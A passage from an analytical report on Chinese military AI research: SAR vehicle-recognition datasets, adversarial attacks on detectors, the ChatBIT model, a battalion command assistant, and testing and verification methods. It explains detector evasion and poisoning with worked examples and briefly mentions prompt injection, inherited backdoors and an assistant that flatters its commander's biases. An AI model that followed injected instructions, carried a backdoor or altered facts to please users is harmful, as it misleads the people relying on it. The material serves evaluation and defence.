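NUDT researchers have since worked on a different weakness, the small size of the public datasets. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) presents a dataset that took nearly two years to assemble, with SAR images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. *SAR-GTR* (2025), a paper that uses the dataset, credits it to a laboratory at NUDT and calls MSTAR too small and idealized to test current methods. Researchers with NUDT degrees and posts also contributed to *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for SAR foundation models, which learn from a large collection of images before being adapted to a particular task.

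This work is about robustness to new places, angles and sensors, rather than to an opponent. It also addresses the lack of data that Chinese military authors have complained about for years. The dataset's paper counts 194,324 images, but Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that this includes each image twice, in two coordinate systems. The version of the public release that Shaya used has 97,375 images.

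Shaya then blacked out the vehicles to test what the networks learn. When only a 16-pixel-wide frame of background remained in the MSTAR images, a modern network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. This is probably because the background in MSTAR differs slightly between vehicle types, and the training and test images share those differences. Other researchers had found the same flaw as early as 2004.

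The backgrounds in ATRNet-STAR also help a network identify the vehicles. The network scored 90.8 percent on whole images and 63.3 percent with the vehicle removed, while guessing would score 2.5 percent. When Shaya trained it on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones, accuracy on whole images fell to 22.8 percent. Showing it only the vehicle raised accuracy to 30.8 percent, so the background was now misleading it. SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 SAR images, scored lower, at 16.8 percent on whole images.

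The viewing angle matters almost as much. Networks tested at an angle 15 degrees from the one they were trained on averaged 57 percent, and those tested 45 degrees away averaged 26 percent. In the MSTAR test that Peng and colleagues used in 2022, the training and test angles differed by only two degrees.

These results make it hard to know how well the earlier robustness figures would hold up in the field. A model that identifies a tank partly from the grass around it may resist changes to the tank for the wrong reason, a problem that Zhang and colleagues call "negative robustness". Peng and colleagues found that a scatterer worked much better when the search started on the vehicle or its shadow than in the background (45.6 percent against 20.9 percent), so their networks did use the vehicle, at least when it was visible. But their defended model's 46.3 percent against three scatterers was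 measured on the same kind of landscape as its training data. In a new landscape, the model might do badly even without an attack.

The PLA also could not use either dataset to measure how well a model recognizes American or Taiwanese equipment. Nine of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR are Soviet designs, and those in ATRNet-STAR are civilian.

The attacks are as far from field use as the defenses. In 2022, Peng and colleagues left real-world tests to future work. Lemeire, Law and colleagues at Adelaide University in Australia reported in *SAIPAS* (2025) that nobody had physically demonstrated such an attack on SAR and that all the published tests were simulations. They also noted that earlier designs assumed the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction in advance. A corner reflector sends its strongest echo back only over a limited range of angles, so a layout that works against one pass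 of a satellite may fail against the next.

Lemeire and colleagues searched for reflector layouts that work when the viewing direction is unknown. In their simulation, four reflectors fooled AConvNet 69.1 percent of the time, again with full access to the model. Peng and colleagues had reached 91.9 percent on that network with three scatterers, but they designed a new set for each image. The two simulations differ in other ways, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that uncertainty about direction makes the attack much less effective. A military university could probably get the radar aircraft, few vehicles and metal reflectors needed for a field trial, and NUDT may have run one without publishing it.

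## Security of network-defense models and language models

Spam filters, virus scanners and intrusion detectors use machine learning to separate harmful data from harmless. People who send harmful data want to deceive these models, so researchers studied attacks on them long before they started altering photographs to fool image classifiers. The survey by Yu and colleagues, of NUDT and Shenzhen University, traces the field back to 2004, when two groups showed that carefully designed e-mails could fool simple spam filters. Yu and colleagues list 24 earlier reviews of attacks on machine learning, only two of which are specifically about network defense.

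### Why the altered file must still work

An attacker who alters a program or network traffic to fool a detector must also keep the attack working. A photograph is still a photograph after a few pixels change, but changing a few bytes of a program may stop it from running, and changing a few bytes of network traffic may make the receiving computer reject it.

Most detectors also don't work on the raw file, which makes this harder. They first convert a file *z* into a list of features φ(*z*), such as its size or the functions it calls. The attacker needs a change *T* that meets two conditions:

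*f*(φ(*T*(*z*))) = "harmless", and *T*(*z*) still does what *z* did

Here *f* is the detector's decision. In an image attack, the gradient shows which pixels to alter, but in this case it shows only which features to alter, and there may be no working file with those features. For example, the gradient might point toward a smaller average packet size with the same number of packets and the same total data, which is arithmetically impossible.

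For this reason, attackers often add material instead of removing it. They can put unused data at the end of a program, or pad and delay network traffic, without affecting what the attack does.

In other ways the attacker has an easier job than someone painting a car. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so the change can be as large as the attacker likes. Weather and camera angle don't matter, and a file that gets past one copy of a scanner will get past every identical copy. If the defender uses a commercial product, the attacker can buy it and privately test thousands of versions of a file against it. Yu and colleagues describe a framework that automates this kind of testing with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which changes get malware past a detector.

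### The survey's attacks and defenses

Yu and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's access, goals and knowledge. They cover evasion of a trained detector, poisoning of its training data, and privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data.

| Attack | How it works | Targets named in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry (evasion) | Adds harmless features to a malicious file, or malicious features to a harmless one | Spam filters, traffic analysis, malware and PDF scanners |
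| Gradient-based (evasion) | Calculates the small changes that make a file look most harmless | Malware and PDF scanners, intrusion detectors |
| Transfer-based (evasion) | Fools one model and reuses the result on another | Malware and PDF scanners, intrusion detectors, detectors of malicious web scripts |
| Availability (poisoning) | Raises the detector's error rate until it is useless | Spam filters, intrusion detectors |
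| Integrity (poisoning) | Makes the detector misclassify certain malware | Anomaly and malware detectors |
| Privacy | Copies the model, reconstructs its training data, or finds out whether a record was in that data | None |

Malicious PDFs are the survey's main example of mimicry. A PDF consists of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts, and the software that opens it ignores objects that nothing refers to. A simple detector might add 3 points for a script that runs on opening, subtract 0.1 for each ordinary object, and block any file that scores above zero. A malicious PDF with ten ordinary objects would score 2 and be blocked. If the attacker copied in 21 unused fonts, the score would drop to −0.1 and the file would get through, with the script still working. The attacker could also start with an ordinary report and insert the script, which the survey calls reverse mimicry.

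The defender could stop subtracting points for ordinary objects. That would defeat both tricks against this detector, but it would also block every legitimate form that contains a script.

Poisoning can be slow enough to escape notice. The survey illustrates it with a detector that calculates the average of past traffic and raises an alarm when new traffic is too far from that average. Suppose that the limit is a distance *r*, and the attacker wants to send something at distance 2*r*. The attacker first sends traffic just inside the limit, always on the same side, and the detector learns from it. If the detector started with 1,000 records, then after *k* poisoned ones the average has moved by about

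*r* · ln(1 + *k*/1,000)

Moving the average by *r* therefore takes about 1,700 records. An attack at distance 4*r* takes about 19,000, because the average becomes harder to move as the detector stores more data. The average is easier to move if the detector discards old traffic to keep up with changes on the network.

The survey's defenses have drawbacks. Using fewer features gives the attacker less to manipulate, but can lower accuracy on normal data. Developers can also use adversarial training or defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first model's output probabilities. However, distillation does poorly against C&W, one of the attacks that Sun and colleagues used on ship images. Developers can counter poisoning by discarding records that look unusual, but each poisoned record in the example above is within the normal range. Differential privacy, which adds random noise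 to hide individual records, is hard to tune because more privacy usually makes the model less useful.

All the evasion defenses in the survey's summary table come from spam or malware detection. The table lists none for intrusion detectors, although it lists three kinds of attack on them. This was a serious gap for anyone defending a military network with machine learning, at least in the literature up to early 2021, when Yu and colleagues stopped collecting papers.

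The survey cites the US military's manual on cyberspace operations, but its abstract covers network defense in general, so the survey is weak evidence that the PLA was using any of these defenses.

### What the ChatBIT team measured

Language models create a similar problem because they also process text that an opponent may have written. One military use for them is open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as news reports and websites. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that existing language models hallucinated too much to be used directly for this work. They therefore built ChatBIT by further training, or fine-tuning, Meta's LLaMA-13B for military questions and conversation.

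Only two of the six authors are at AMS: Geng Guotong at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei at the Defense Innovation Institute. The first author and two others are at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and one is at Minzu University. A Beijing city science foundation funded the work. The paper appeared in 国防科技, a journal that NUDT publishes, but that doesn't mean NUDT took part in the research.

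The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them for fine-tuning. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, cites the paper for a cheap method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves each large table of numbers *W* in the model unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

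*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Many of the tables in LLaMA-13B have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million values. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, a common choice, the developer trains only 81,920 values per table, or 0.3 percent as many. A university group can afford that, so ChatBIT's existence is weak evidence of a large military program.

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another model built on LLaMA-13B, on military questions. ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. All four measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. ROUGE-1, in its simplest form, is

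ROUGE-1 = words of the reference that also appear in the answer ÷ words in the reference

ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. BLEU measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the reference and penalizes answers that are too short.

None of these scores measures whether an answer is true. Suppose the reference is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometers." A model that answers "The missile has a range of 900 kilometers" matches seven of the eight words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 87.5 percent. A model that answers "It can hit targets 300 kilometers away" is correct but scores 25 percent.

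Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information. Their scores show only that its answers were slightly closer in wording to the reference answers. Fine-tuning on military dialogue would probably have that effect even if the model invented facts as often as before. Testing whether hallucination had decreased would require counting the factual errors in its answers, preferably including its answers to some questions it could not possibly answer correctly.

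Cheung describes two examples in the paper where ChatBIT did better. It described the US Army Research Laboratory accurately, while Vicuna-13B did not, and it explained a Chinese measure of combat effectiveness in more depth. The first is at least a question of fact, but two examples chosen by the model's developers are weak evidence of its error rate.

The comparison also did not include an attacker. Anyone who can publish a web page could in principle add false material to a dataset collected online, so ChatBIT's training data may be vulnerable to the kind of poisoning that Yu and colleagues describe.

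### What others inferred about ChatBIT

A performance figure reported for ChatBIT probably belongs to a different model. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open source Llama model* reported that ChatBIT allegedly reached about 90 percent of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4, but Cheung gives that figure for Vicuna-13B. Cheung's comparison also seems slightly off, because Vicuna's developers had claimed 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT, as judged by GPT-4.

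Some of the limits associated with ChatBIT also come from sources on other subjects. Cheung writes that Chinese researchers found Llama's training data too general for military use and too thin in Chinese. He cites an article about a local police force for the first point and, for the second, a paper on Aiwu, a separate model whose developers are connected with the People's Armed Police. He also mentions datasets built from classified documents, citing an article on policing. Zhang and colleagues themselves stress a different limit, hallucination.

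Accounts differ on how close ChatBIT was to use. Cheung says the AMS experts considered it ready to deploy for answering military questions and supporting operations. But a Reuters report in Taipei Times (2024) quotes the paper as saying that strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions "will be explored" after further technical work. Reuters could not confirm what the model could do.

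The same report called 100,000 records relatively few, and Tom's Hardware contrasted them with the trillions of data points used to train the latest models. The comparison is not quite fair, because those trillions are used to train a model from scratch, and LLaMA-13B had already been trained that way. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on only about 70,000 conversations. Meta's objection that the model was already outdated in 2024 was stronger.

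### AMS and NUDT work on unreliable language models

ChatBIT was one of several related projects. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the US threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes articles and patent applications on using language models for military intelligence, many of them from Geng's center at AMS.

The center's researchers were interested in the technology but fairly cautious about it. Tang Shanhong and colleagues (2023) warned that foreign competitors could use AI to forge technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts. They also described a problem particular to intelligence work, where the most useful training material is often secret and therefore hard to use. They recommended introducing the models gradually, evaluating them afterward, having people and models work together on each product, and developing ways to trace the sources of a model's claims.

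Sun Yazhou and colleagues, also from the center, studied command systems in *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control* (2024). They used a conceptual model to follow information through the cycle from observation to action, and concluded that ChatGPT-like tools could greatly improve intelligence but that the tools' limits could have "catastrophic consequences". The paper identifies where errors could do harm but does not measure how often they occur.

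At NUDT, Yuan Weilin and colleagues (2024) reviewed how to combine public information when an opponent is trying to deceive the analyst. They argued that AI-generated fakes make the huge amount of online material much harder to exploit. The article came from two NUDT colleges, one of which, the College of Information and Communication, left the university in 2025.

Three patent applications from late 2024 show what some of these researchers were building:

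- Geng and colleagues at AMS proposed fine-tuning a general model to write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. They argued that general models lack the understanding and judgment that military open-source intelligence needs.
- NUDT researchers proposed an agent that works out which satellite data a user's request requires and then processes and analyzes it. They repeatedly mention Meta's Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B.
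- The AMS Institute of Systems Engineering proposed using large models together with smaller ones to produce intelligence summaries at low cost.

Haver's summaries of the three give no error rates. She did not check technical claims in any of her sources, and she warns that developers have an incentive to exaggerate. A mention of a model in a patent also doesn't prove that anyone used the model. The Systems Engineering application, for example, mentions Anthropic's Claude, three models from Google DeepMind, and several from Meta and OpenAI.

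Anyone who builds on another organization's model may inherit a backdoor planted by its developer. Haver thinks the PLA was very probably quick to adopt models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Using them would reduce the PLA's dependence on foreign developers, but domestic models also hallucinate.

### The battalion assistant

In April 2026, news sites in several countries reported that an AI assistant from NUDT had outperformed experienced officers in a simulated amphibious landing. The underlying paper appeared on March 12 in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*, with Bo Huang of NUDT as lead author, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026).

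The assistant combines a language model with current battlefield data, mainly to identify the most important information a commander lacks. In the simulation, it detected an enemy armored battalion on the move, compared the situation with military doctrine, and identified a lack of information about the enemy's reserves, which could be waiting in ambush. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) says that the assistant then assigned reconnaissance units to find them, while Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* says that it recommended sending them. Only the first account would mean that software was directing troops, even simulated ones.

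NUDT tested the assistant against five military experts who had an average of 12 years of service. The press accounts, including The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, agree on the two headline numbers but not on what they measure:

| Outlet | "43 percent" | "Over 90 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| CW Pakistan | The command team acted faster than before | Accuracy in recalling vital data under jamming |
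| La República | The cycle from observation to action improved | Precision in retrieving key data when communications failed |
| The Defense Post | The AI decided faster than experienced commanders | Accuracy in identifying relevant information |

A team working faster with an assistant is a different result from a machine beating people. The figure is also ambiguous because it could mean 43 percent less time or 43 percent more speed. A decision that used to take 100 seconds would take 57 seconds under the first reading and about 70 under the second. La República also says that response time fell by almost half, which fits the first reading better. The figure does not measure the quality of the decisions.

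The claim about jamming is the hardest to interpret because it could describe either of two abilities. Retrieving reports that arrived before the link failed is mostly a matter of storage, and software should do it better than a tired officer. Working out what the enemy has done since then would be much more impressive. Focus, a Ukrainian news site, describes the assistant using information it had received earlier, which suggests retrieval.

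The number may also reflect a mistranslated technical term. In information retrieval, "recall" is the share of the important items that a system finds, and "precision" is the share of its results that are important. If there were 20 critical facts and the assistant returned 30 items, 18 of them critical, its recall would be 90 percent but its precision only 60 percent, and a commander would still have to weed out 12 irrelevant items.

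At best, the test showed how the assistant handles missing information. CW Pakistan and La República describe jammed or interrupted communications, not false reports planted by an enemy. An assistant that handles lost messages well could still fail badly against deception, because it would have to doubt some of the messages it receives. It could also fail badly against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a language model reads, which the model may then follow.

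The number of reports adds little confidence in the figures, because at least some of them repeat one newspaper's reading of one paper. Digi24 and The Defense Post both credit the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper whose account of an earlier paper in the same journal was disputed. In January 2024 the newspaper reported that a military laboratory had linked its AI to commercial language models, including one from the Chinese technology company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 percent on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the researchers had run no experiment on Baidu's model. The 2026 report may still be correct, but the 43 and 90 percent figures should be treated as provisional until someone checks them against Huang's paper.

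The word "deploys" in CW Pakistan's headline also overstates the evidence. According to the article, the developers had built the assistant into a command platform that can support a battalion. La República and The Defense Post describe the assistant as being tested. Integration into command software is a step beyond a patent application, but it is still possible that no ordinary battalion has used the assistant.

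The developers acknowledge some limits. According to La República, the assistant depends heavily on historical data and may perform poorly in unprecedented situations. Focus adds that it was trained for coastal operations and is untested in cities or mountains. It also lacks a reference point for a new commander with no record of past decisions, which Digi24 calls a "cold start" problem.

That last limit implies that the assistant adapts to the officer it serves, which is itself a risk. Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that *PLA Daily* warned in June 2026 about AI that alters facts to suit its users' biases. An assistant that has learned from a commander who rarely asks about enemy reserves might stop pointing out that they are missing. NUDT could test this by training one copy of the assistant on a cautious commander's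 records and another on a reckless commander's, then giving both the same battle and checking whether each still asks where the reserves are.

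## Testing and verifying AI before military use

NUDT compared its battalion assistant with five military experts in a simulated landing. Such a trial can show that a system is promising, but before using it, an army also needs to know how often it will fail, in what conditions, and whether an enemy can make it fail more often. In the early 2020s, Chinese military authors complained that the PLA lacked the standards and test methods to find out. AMS researchers have since proposed some methods. For a few narrow claims, formal verification can replace testing with mathematical proof.

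### From the conditions of use to the pass mark

Suppose a tester has to decide whether a drone may carry a model that detects missile launchers. The tester must settle, in order, the conditions of use, the failure that matters most, how to measure it, the test images, the disturbances to add to them, and the pass mark. A poor choice at any step can make a bad model look good.

The conditions include the drone's height, its camera, the terrain, the season and what the enemy is likely to do. A list based only on the images already available leaves out any conditions nobody has photographed. The radar network that Shaya tested did far worse when the scenery changed.

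The model can fail by missing a launcher or by reporting one that isn't there, and overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose the drone passes 10,000 vehicles, 10 of which are launchers. A model that never reports a launcher is 99.9 percent accurate but useless. Another model finds 9 of the 10 but is less accurate, at 99.0 percent, because it also flags 1 percent of the other vehicles, which makes about 100 false alarms. Fewer than one in ten of its reports are correct, so it might help an analyst who checks every report but would be dangerous if it fired missiles by itself. The tester therefore has to know who or what will act on the output before choosing a measure.

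The test images have to be numerous and independent. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 300 trials and no mistakes, the tester can rule out a failure rate much above 1 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a mistake. Three hundred frames from a single flight don't count as 300 independent trials, because they show the same vehicles in the same light.

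The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, notes that an AI system's capability depends on the data used to create it, which challenges traditional test methods. Retraining a model on new images in effect creates a new system, so the old test results may no longer apply.

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), another chapter of that National Academies study, distinguishes attacks on the AI by an adversary from the risks of using it in the field. Testers need to include both kinds of disturbance, such as camouflage for the first and fog for the second. A weak attack will make the model look more robust than it is, as happened in Sun and colleagues' test on ships. An unrealistic attack can make it look less robust than it is, as the simple rendering of the AMS team's car camouflage did.

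A pass mark based on average accuracy can hide a serious weakness. A model that finds 99 percent of launchers in each of four kinds of weather but 79 percent in fog averages 95 percent, and an enemy can wait for fog. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad model will pass. If each bad model has a one in ten chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits ten has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through. Using fresh test images each time does not solve this, so the tester also has to limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark.

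### Complaints about standards and tests

Several authors Bresnick read thought the PLA lacked adequate technical standards, meaning shared rules for such things as data formats, interfaces and test methods. Some wrote that standardization of intelligent weapons was still in its early stages. Others complained that developers were building unmanned boats, unmanned submarines and intelligent support equipment without robust standards, or that the PLA had no standards for collecting and managing data. One article described systems as developing in "scattered and chaotic conditions."

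The authors mostly worried about whether systems would work together. If one drone reports positions in a format that another cannot read, the two can't share a target. Some cited the United States, which they believed had delayed expanding its unmanned forces while it tried to get existing systems to communicate. They wanted common standards for algorithms, data, networks and the testing of intelligent weapons, and some suggested creating organizations to write them.

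The researchers generally agreed that soldiers need to see an intelligent system tested before they can trust it, but saw several obstacles. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet in a future war. Trials are expensive and can be dangerous. The researchers also found it hard to evaluate how "intelligent" a system is, though this is perhaps the wrong thing to evaluate, since a commander needs to know whether the system does its job.

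Their proposals included standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, better simulations, and dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment. Several authors wanted manufacturers, network suppliers and users to test each part separately, and then the whole system. Testing the whole system matters because small failure rates add up. If a mission needs five components and each works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five will work together only 77 percent of the time. Components can also interfere with each other, and testing a single drone would not reveal this.

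Bresnick counts poor standards and limited testing among the most serious threats to China's plans for AI-enabled warfare. The evidence for weak testing is more limited than this suggests. Bresnick notes that the articles give more detail on how to improve testing than on existing problems, and some of the complaints, such as the impossibility of testing every situation, apply to any military. In the same period, the US Department of Defense funded work on similar questions, including *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), which set out guidance from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Bresnick suggests that China and the United States could discuss standards for testing military AI.

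### New standards in 2025

Chinese organizations have written standards since then. In 2020 Xu, in *Research on the Standard System Framework of Intelligent Weaponry*, was still proposing an overall structure for them. Xu worked at the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, which belongs to a state-owned defense electronics company. By late 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society, had published at least four relevant standards:

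- *Technical Requirements for Reliability of Complex Intelligent Systems* (2025), on September 12
- *Collaborative Awareness, Decision-Making, and Control for Unmanned Systems* (2025), on verification testing, on September 29
- *Technical Requirements for Testability of Complex Intelligent Systems* (2025), on November 20
- *Technical Requirements for Functional Safety of Complex Intelligent Systems* (2025), also on November 20.

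In Chinese equipment engineering, "testability" (测试性) usually means how easily technicians can detect and locate faults in a system. A drone can be highly testable in this sense and still mistake a bus for a tank. The standard on unmanned systems is closer to the paper's demand for tests of several machines working together, and it includes an overall procedure for such tests.

These standards partly address the complaint that none existed. However, they are voluntary, as society standards in China generally are, and the PLA has a separate series of standards for its own equipment. They are evidence that Chinese specialists see a need for common rules, but weak evidence that a PLA buyer would reject a system that did not meet them.

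### A vulnerability score from AMS

*Assessment of Vulnerability in Intelligent Weapon Systems Based on Cloud Model* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) is the clearest AMS work on evaluating weapons. All six authors are at the AMS Institute of Systems Engineering. They argue that defects in AI technology make intelligent weapons vulnerable and that this has become an important issue for the weapons' development. They analyzed these vulnerabilities, drew up 14 indicators, and used a cloud model to assess them.

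A cloud model has nothing to do with cloud computing. It is a way of turning opinions into numbers while keeping a record of how much the experts disagree. In the usual version, each expert scores an indicator, for example from 0 for no vulnerability to 100 for extreme vulnerability. An analyst then summarizes the scores with three numbers:

- Expectation, *Ex*, is the average score.
- Entropy, *En*, measures the spread. It equals √(π/2) times the average distance of the scores from *Ex*.
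- Hyper-entropy, *He*, measures how uncertain the spread itself is. It equals √|*S*² − *En*²|, where *S*² is the variance of the scores. It is close to zero if the scores follow a bell curve.

Suppose five experts assess how vulnerable a weapon is to camouflage, and five others assess how vulnerable it is to poisoned training data:

| Indicator | Scores | *Ex* | *En* | *He* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
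| Camouflage | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72 | 70 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Poisoned data | 40, 55, 70, 85, 100 | 70 | 22.6 | 7.3 |

An ordinary average would be 70 for both. The cloud model shows that the experts agree about camouflage and have little idea about poisoning, so a sensible buyer would order more tests on poisoning. But the model cannot show whether the experts are right, because five people who share a mistaken belief would also produce a very narrow cloud.

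The next step is to combine the indicators. The analyst gives each one a weight *w*, with all the weights adding up to 1, and calculates

total = *w*₁*Ex*₁ + *w*₂*Ex*₂ + … + *w*₁₄*Ex*₁₄

for a set of 14. The analyst then compares the result with reference clouds for grades such as "low" or "high" vulnerability and picks the closest.

A weighted total can hide a fatal weakness. If all 14 indicators had the same weight, a weapon that scored 20 on thirteen of them and 100 on the last would get a total of 25.7. That looks fairly safe, but an enemy would attack the weakness that scored 100. Unequal weights help only if the experts know in advance which weakness the enemy will choose. A tester could avoid the problem by setting a limit for each indicator as well as for the total.

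Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 framework from the PLA's Army Research Institute, which is separate from AMS. It appears to aim more narrowly at evaluating defenses against backdoors. A defense is easier to check by experiment than a general score for a weapon, because testers can plant backdoors in some models and count how many the defense finds. That count would still be a poor guide to how well the defense finds kinds of backdoors the testers had not thought of.

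### Generating tests and reading the results

Others at the same AMS institute have studied how AI could do some of the testing. *AI-Assisted Security Testing Techniques for Intelligent Systems* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews two stages, building a benchmark and generating individual test cases. It introduces the subject by describing AI's growing use in the economy and society rather than in weapons. A program can search far faster than a person for inputs that make a model fail, but someone has to know the right answer for each input. If an image generator adds so much snow to a picture of a launcher that nobody can recognize it, a wrong label from the model being tested is not really an error.

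A paper in the same issue of the journal comes closer to a field problem. *Robustness Test and Evaluation Method of Unmanned Vessel Intelligent Recognition Algorithm for Strong Interference Confrontation* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for testing software that recognizes objects from an unmanned boat. The method includes a set of indicators, a test procedure, simulated sea states and weather, and deliberate attacks on the algorithm. It covers both accidental and hostile disturbances, which many of the experiments in earlier sections did not. The research team comes from a shipbuilding institute, two numbered PLA units and Zhejiang University, not from AMS or NUDT. They checked the method in simulation, and spray on a real lens may behave differently.

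The results of field trials can also be hard to interpret. In *Preliminary Exploration of Test Data Analysis Technology for Intelligent System Based on Large Model*, Jin and Bao (2026) argue that older methods are poorly suited to the volume and variety of data from trials of military AI. They propose an analysis system that combines a large language model with causal inference, a family of methods for separating causes from coincidences. For example, if a drone missed most of its targets on rainy nights, causal inference could help determine whether rain or darkness caused the misses, provided that the drone had also flown on dry nights or rainy days.

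The paper may be NUDT work, since Jin Guang shares a name with a reliability specialist there. The journal received it in January 2024 and published it in May 2026, so its assessment of language models may be out of date. A language model that misreads a trial could make a bad weapon look good, so testers would have to test the analysis software too.

### Measuring the model itself

Instead of relying on experts' scores, which are opinions, evaluators can run a model and measure how it performs. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) proposed 23 measures for image classifiers in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*. They argued that most researchers look only at accuracy or the attack's success rate, so other researchers soon break defenses that had seemed strong. Most of the authors are at Beihang University, a civilian university with close ties to the defense industry.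 One is at the National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation in Beijing, but the byline does not name the laboratory's parent organization, so it does not establish a link to AMS.

The measures fall into several groups:

| What is measured | Example | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness of the test | Share of each neuron's normal range that the test images reach | The test exercised more of the network |
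| Visibility of the attack | Average size of the changes to the image | People are more likely to notice the attack |
| Confidence in wrong answers | Average confidence when an attack succeeds | The model is more badly fooled |
| Ordinary disturbance | Error rate averaged over several strengths of, say, blur | Blur causes more errors |
| Stability over time | How often the label changes between successive noisy images | The model is less steady |

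The measure of thoroughness works as follows. Each neuron in a network produces a number, and Guo and colleagues record the lowest and highest values that it produces on the training images. They divide that range into 100 sections and count how many the test images reach:

coverage = sections reached ÷ (100 × number of neurons)

If a network had three neurons and the test images reached 240 of the 300 sections, coverage would be 80 percent. Measuring coverage helps identify tests that are too limited, but it can't replace the list of conditions, because a set of images could reach most of the sections without including any launchers under nets.

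Some of the measures are easy to misread. The framework defines "adversarial accuracy" as the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong under white-box attack, but as the share it gets right under black-box attack, so a score of 80 percent indicates a weak model in the first case and a strong one in the second. The relative measure of disturbance is the error rate on disturbed images minus the error rate on clean ones. By that measure, a model whose error rate rises from 5 to 25 percent in fog looks worse than one whose error rate rises from 30 to 40 percent, although the first model makes fewer mistakes in both conditions.

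Guo and colleagues tried the framework on three public collections of ordinary images. Some defenses with high adversarial accuracy did badly on the more demanding measures, which supports using more than one measure. The team also recommends testing with several types of attack. A military tester would still have to choose which measures to use and set a pass mark for each.

### Proof for a range of inputs

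The property that researchers most often try to prove by formal verification is local robustness, which holds when the model's decision stays the same for every input within distance *e* of a given input *x*:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with |*x*′ − *x*| ≤ *e*

For an image, *x* is the list of pixel values and the distance is often the largest change to any one of them.

Researchers at NUDT's computing college have worked on proving properties of neural networks. In 2020 Liu Wanwei, Wang Ji and two co-authors published a method for stating such properties in a formal logic and checking them automatically. It applies to a common type of network that uses an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The approach comes from software engineering, where a program has to meet a written specification.

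A network with one input and one ReLU is enough to show how a proof works. It first calculates

*h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

and then the margin

*m* = 3*h* − 2

If *m* is positive, the network reports a launcher. At *x* = 1, *h* is 1 and *m* is 1, so it does. The verifier follows the whole range of possible inputs through the two formulas:

| *e* | Range of *x* | Range of *h* | Range of *m* | Result |
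|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Always positive, so the decision is proved stable |
| 0.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.4 to 1.6 | −0.8 to 2.8 | Fails, for example at *x* = 0.7 |

The margin reaches zero when *h* = 2/3, which happens at *x* = 5/6. The limit is therefore *e* = 1/6, and the decision is stable for any smaller distance.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the failure in the second row. The network gives the wrong answer only when *x* is below 5/6, which is 22 percent of the range, so five random trials would all pass about 28 percent of the time. In a real image model, failures can occur in a far smaller share of the range, so random trials could pass almost every time.

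### Why proofs are hard to extend

The example was easy because 2*x* − 1 stayed positive, so the ReLU never switched off. If *e* were 0.6, *x* could fall to 0.4, so the ReLU could be on or off and the verifier would have to consider both cases. With 30 such ReLUs, there are up to 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. ResNet101, the network that Sun and colleagues attacked, has millions of ReLU outputs for each image. Exact methods can rule out many combinations without checking them one by one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of such ReLUs.

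A method that needs less computation calculates a range for each neuron separately, as in the table above, but the resulting range for the margin can be too wide. Suppose a network has two identical ReLUs, both equal to max(0, *x*), and the margin is the first minus the second plus 0.1. The ReLUs always cancel, so the margin is always 0.1 and the decision never changes. But if *x* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the method lets each ReLU vary independently over that range. The calculated margin then ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, which includes negative values, so the method cannot prove that the decision never changes. Over many layers, these errors can build up until the ranges are useless.

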